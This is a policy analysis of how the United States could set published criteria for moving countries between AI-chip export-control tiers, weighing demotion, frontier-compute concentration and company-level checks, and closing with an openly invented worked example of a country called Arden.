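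### Whether Washington can undo a promotion

Demoting a country is legally easy but politically difficult. BIS's rule moving Venezuela to a more restrictive group took effect the day it was published, and BIS can withdraw a license exception without notice. But when Japan demoted South Korea, South Korea retaliated, and the dispute spread to military intelligence. American companies with data centers in a promoted country would also lobby against its demotion.

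Demoting a country doesn't recover the chips it has already imported. A country could import several years' worth while it was in a less restrictive tier and then stop cooperating. Its chips would become outdated as newer ones came out, but they would still be useful for years.

BIS has taken approval away from companies before. In December 2024, it removed three companies in China from its validated end-user program, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). But relations with China were already poor, so this doesn't show that BIS would do the same to a friendly country's largest data-center operator.

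G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it or G42 becomes an American company. The advantage of a default expiry is that officials can end the status without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But a data center takes years to pay for itself, and lenders may not like a status that lasts nine months.

Moving a country to a less restrictive tier is hard to reverse if it proves to be a mistake. That risk is a reason to promote countries slowly and in stages, but only a weak reason to keep the conditions secret, because a promotion agreed in private is just as hard to reverse.

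### Keeping frontier computing at home

Some supporters of controls would object to a route even if no chips were diverted. The Carnegie Endowment called their position a "strategy of control" and identified a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as its clearest statement. Aschenbrenner expected AI to transform the global balance of power within a few years, and wanted AI infrastructure to stay in the United States and a small group of close allies.

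The main worry in this argument is the host government. Officials with physical access to a data center could steal model weights or training data, and the article cited the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. A government could also seize the facility if it thought a breakthrough was near, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some people also argue on safety grounds that if more countries can build frontier models, each has more reason to rush and less time for testing.

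Opponents of this strategy think AI will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so a short lead matters less than wide use of American technology. They also argue that export controls can create competitors, and cite American restrictions on commercial satellites, which may have helped other countries' space industries grow. In its later article, the Carnegie Endowment raised a practical problem with keeping everything at home, which is that the United States may not be able to build power supplies fast enough. American companies would build more slowly without the electricity available in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway.

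That last point is convincing, but it supports building in closely allied countries, which most advocates of export controls already accept. It gives little support for building in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

A test of a country's export controls can show that its government is good at catching smugglers, but not that it would never seize a data center. If officials hold Aschenbrenner's view of how fast AI will develop and publish a route to the top tier anyway, they will probably end up either refusing countries that have passed the test or approving clusters they think are dangerous.

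By publishing a limit on access, Washington could keep other governments from spending years working toward something it never meant to give them. Egan wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners with "subfrontier" computing power. A route could offer generous access below a stated cluster size and require a separate decision for anything larger. Some governments would resent the limit, as they did in 2025, but they could at least decide whether the access on offer justified the reforms.

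### Checking companies instead of countries

Another objection is that countries are the wrong thing to test, because companies are the ones that buy and divert chips. The Megaspeed allegations that Ang reported involved subsidiaries in several countries, so no single national government could have seen the whole alleged scheme.

Anthropic cited two earlier cases that also fit this view. In one, a South Korean company helped send 53,000 restricted chips to China between 2020 and 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put South Korea in its top tier. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, so they can't have been mainly data-center AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. In the other case, Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips. Both countries have capable governments, but that wasn't enough to stop these companies.

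Several BIS controls already apply to companies or buildings, including the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies wherever they are located and the November limit on computing power for Chinese customers. That limit covers linked data centers, so Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

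Checking individual companies is fairer to honest buyers than judging them by their country's tier. A careful Malaysian operator could qualify without waiting for Malaysia's customs service to improve, and BIS could punish one that broke the rules without insulting the Malaysian government.

On the other hand, Anthropic pointed out that Chinese firms set up shell companies in third countries very quickly. BIS can approve companies it knows, but a new company has no record to check. There may also be many new companies, since Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-center projects, though many of these may never need controlled chips. BIS also can't search offices abroad when something goes wrong, so Indonesian officials had to search one in Jakarta.

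The evidence on whether diversion follows companies or national controls is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment observed that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States restricted chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. It expected smuggling to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America, if the United States also restricted exports to Southeast Asia. This suggests that smugglers choose countries deliberately, but they seem to be avoiding American license requirements rather than strict local customs enforcement. A better test would compare how many chips go missing in countries with strong and weak domestic controls. Neither Carnegie nor Anthropic made that comparison, which would be very hard without chip registries.

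A country's tier should depend on what only its government can do, such as keeping a registry, searching buildings and prosecuting smugglers. BIS should assess each company's customers and security separately from the country's tier. A company that passed this assessment could then keep its access even if its government was still working to meet its own requirements.

### Whether a written test binds Washington

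Supporters of written routes have the most difficulty explaining why anyone should trust the test to stay the same, since governments have changed their own criteria before. South Korea demoted Japan in 2019 by adding a new criterion, and four months after issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would drop it.

BIS could easily withdraw a test that it wrote by itself. According to the Federal Register notice on the UAE, the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirements for public comment and a delayed start. BIS used that exemption to help the UAE, but it could also use it to cancel a route immediately.

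BIS's written advice hasn't been very durable either. Its November rule largely reversed what it had told companies about remote access. Morrison Foerster reported that the rule also contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centers that had already been serving Chinese customers. A company that relied on the old advice may now have to argue about whether it broke the law.

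A commitment from the Bureau of Industry and Security alone may not be worth much, since the bureau attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

A law is harder to withdraw than a regulation, but putting a test in law isn't enough. In the 1980s, Congress directed the president to certify countries with good export controls, and no administration ever certified one. The AUKUS law, which worked better, also left the judgment to the executive branch but set a deadline for reporting an answer to Congress. The State Department initially said no, and then had to explain what would happen next.

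A written test probably can't force the United States to move a country to a less restrictive tier. But it can make a refusal visible and embarrassing, especially if officials must give their decision by a fixed date to someone who can hold them to account. Some governments would like a stronger promise, but South Korea would have welcomed this one in 2020.

### A route for an imaginary country

Arden, an imaginary trading country, illustrates how the parts of a written route could work together. It has about 60,000 H100-class chips in its data centers, and BIS has just added it to the November list after finding that a local company shipped servers to China. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real route would need different ones.

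BIS first publishes the criteria. Arden must pass a law that requires permits for the export, re-export and transit of advanced chips, with real penalties. It must keep a registry of every importer and the location of every chip, and require data centers to report large Chinese customers. It must answer American requests about suspicious companies within 30 days. It must pass the inspection of 300 chips. None of these criteria concerns investment, military bases or votes at the United Nations.

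Arden moves up in steps, so that Washington never has to make one large and risky decision:

| Step | What Arden has to show | Terms for buyers in Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | License for each shipment, except for companies with US headquarters |
| 1 | The law and the registry | Approved local companies can buy without a license |
| 2 | One successful inspection and prompt answers to requests | Officials presume approval for everyone else |
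| 3 | A second successful inspection a year later | No license because of the destination, up to a published cluster size |

Step 1 resembles the UAE's current terms, and step 2 serves much the same purpose as the intermediate tier CSIS proposed. The early steps matter because passing legislation takes considerable effort, and a government needs benefits it can show voters before the final promotion. The limit at step 3 explicitly addresses the concern about frontier computing.

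Someone has to decide whether Arden has passed. One model is the committee that manages the Entity List, which includes the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in December 2024, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The same rule would make Arden's exit much harder than its entry. Suppose each of four departments has a 0.8 chance of agreeing that Arden has passed, and they decide independently:

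Unanimous vote: 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

At least three of four: (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2) + 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82

The voting rule alone would halve Arden's chances. In practice the departments would look at the same inspection results and influence one another, so the effect would be smaller. Arden should still prefer a majority vote. Inspectors from BIS and Arden would do the fieldwork together. The Treasury and the National Security Council would agree to the criteria at the start, so that they would be less likely to overrule the result later.

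The committee has 180 days to decide after Arden applies for a step, compared with 120 days in the AUKUS law, because inspectors have to travel and find the chips. If the committee misses the deadline, the Commerce Secretary has to explain the delay to Congress within two weeks. Arden doesn't move up automatically, since that would reward it for a shortage of American staff.

Arden reaches step 1 in its first year, then fails its first inspection because inspectors can't find 14 of the 300 chips. Arden has a right to reasons, so the committee must tell it which criterion it failed and, as far as possible, why. Eleven of the missing chips belonged to two companies. The committee gives Arden the companies' names in confidence and withholds only the intelligence that would expose a source. Arden raids both companies, prosecutes one, and applies again six months later. This time three chips are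 missing, and Arden moves to step 2.

The right to reasons would also help if the real concern were something else. If Washington were mainly worried about a Chinese company's planned data center in Arden, as one newspaper guessed about Brazil, the committee would have to say so or approve the promotion. Arden could then decide whether the data center was worth keeping.

BIS reviews the route every year because any figure expressed in computing power goes out of date, but it has to be careful about how fast it raises the limits. The Carnegie Endowment suggested cutting the limit for license-free purchases to about 300 H100 equivalents and then doubling it every year for three years, to 2,400. If chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, as CSIS assumed, performance would only about triple in that time, while the limit would grow eightfold. A buyer could then import more than two and a half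 times as many of the newest chips at the end as at the beginning. A formula tied to measured performance would avoid this.

Arden must also pass a BIS inspection every year to keep its place. BIS publishes the grounds for demotion in advance. Arden drops one step if it fails an inspection, refuses to admit inspectors or leaves a request unanswered for 60 days. It goes back to the start if it repeals the law or if its own officials turn out to be helping smugglers. BIS can suspend new shipments at once in an emergency, but it must give reasons and decide within 90 days whether to demote Arden or lift the suspension.

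In its fourth year, Arden is at step 3 when its customs service discovers that a company has sent 2,400 chips to China. That is 4% of the chips in the country, enough to fail most inspections. If BIS demoted Arden for the loss alone, the next customs officer to find a smuggler would have a good reason not to report it. So the published grounds for demotion include an exception for losses that a government finds, reports and prosecutes itself. BIS blacklists the company, Arden charges its directors, and Arden stays at step 3.
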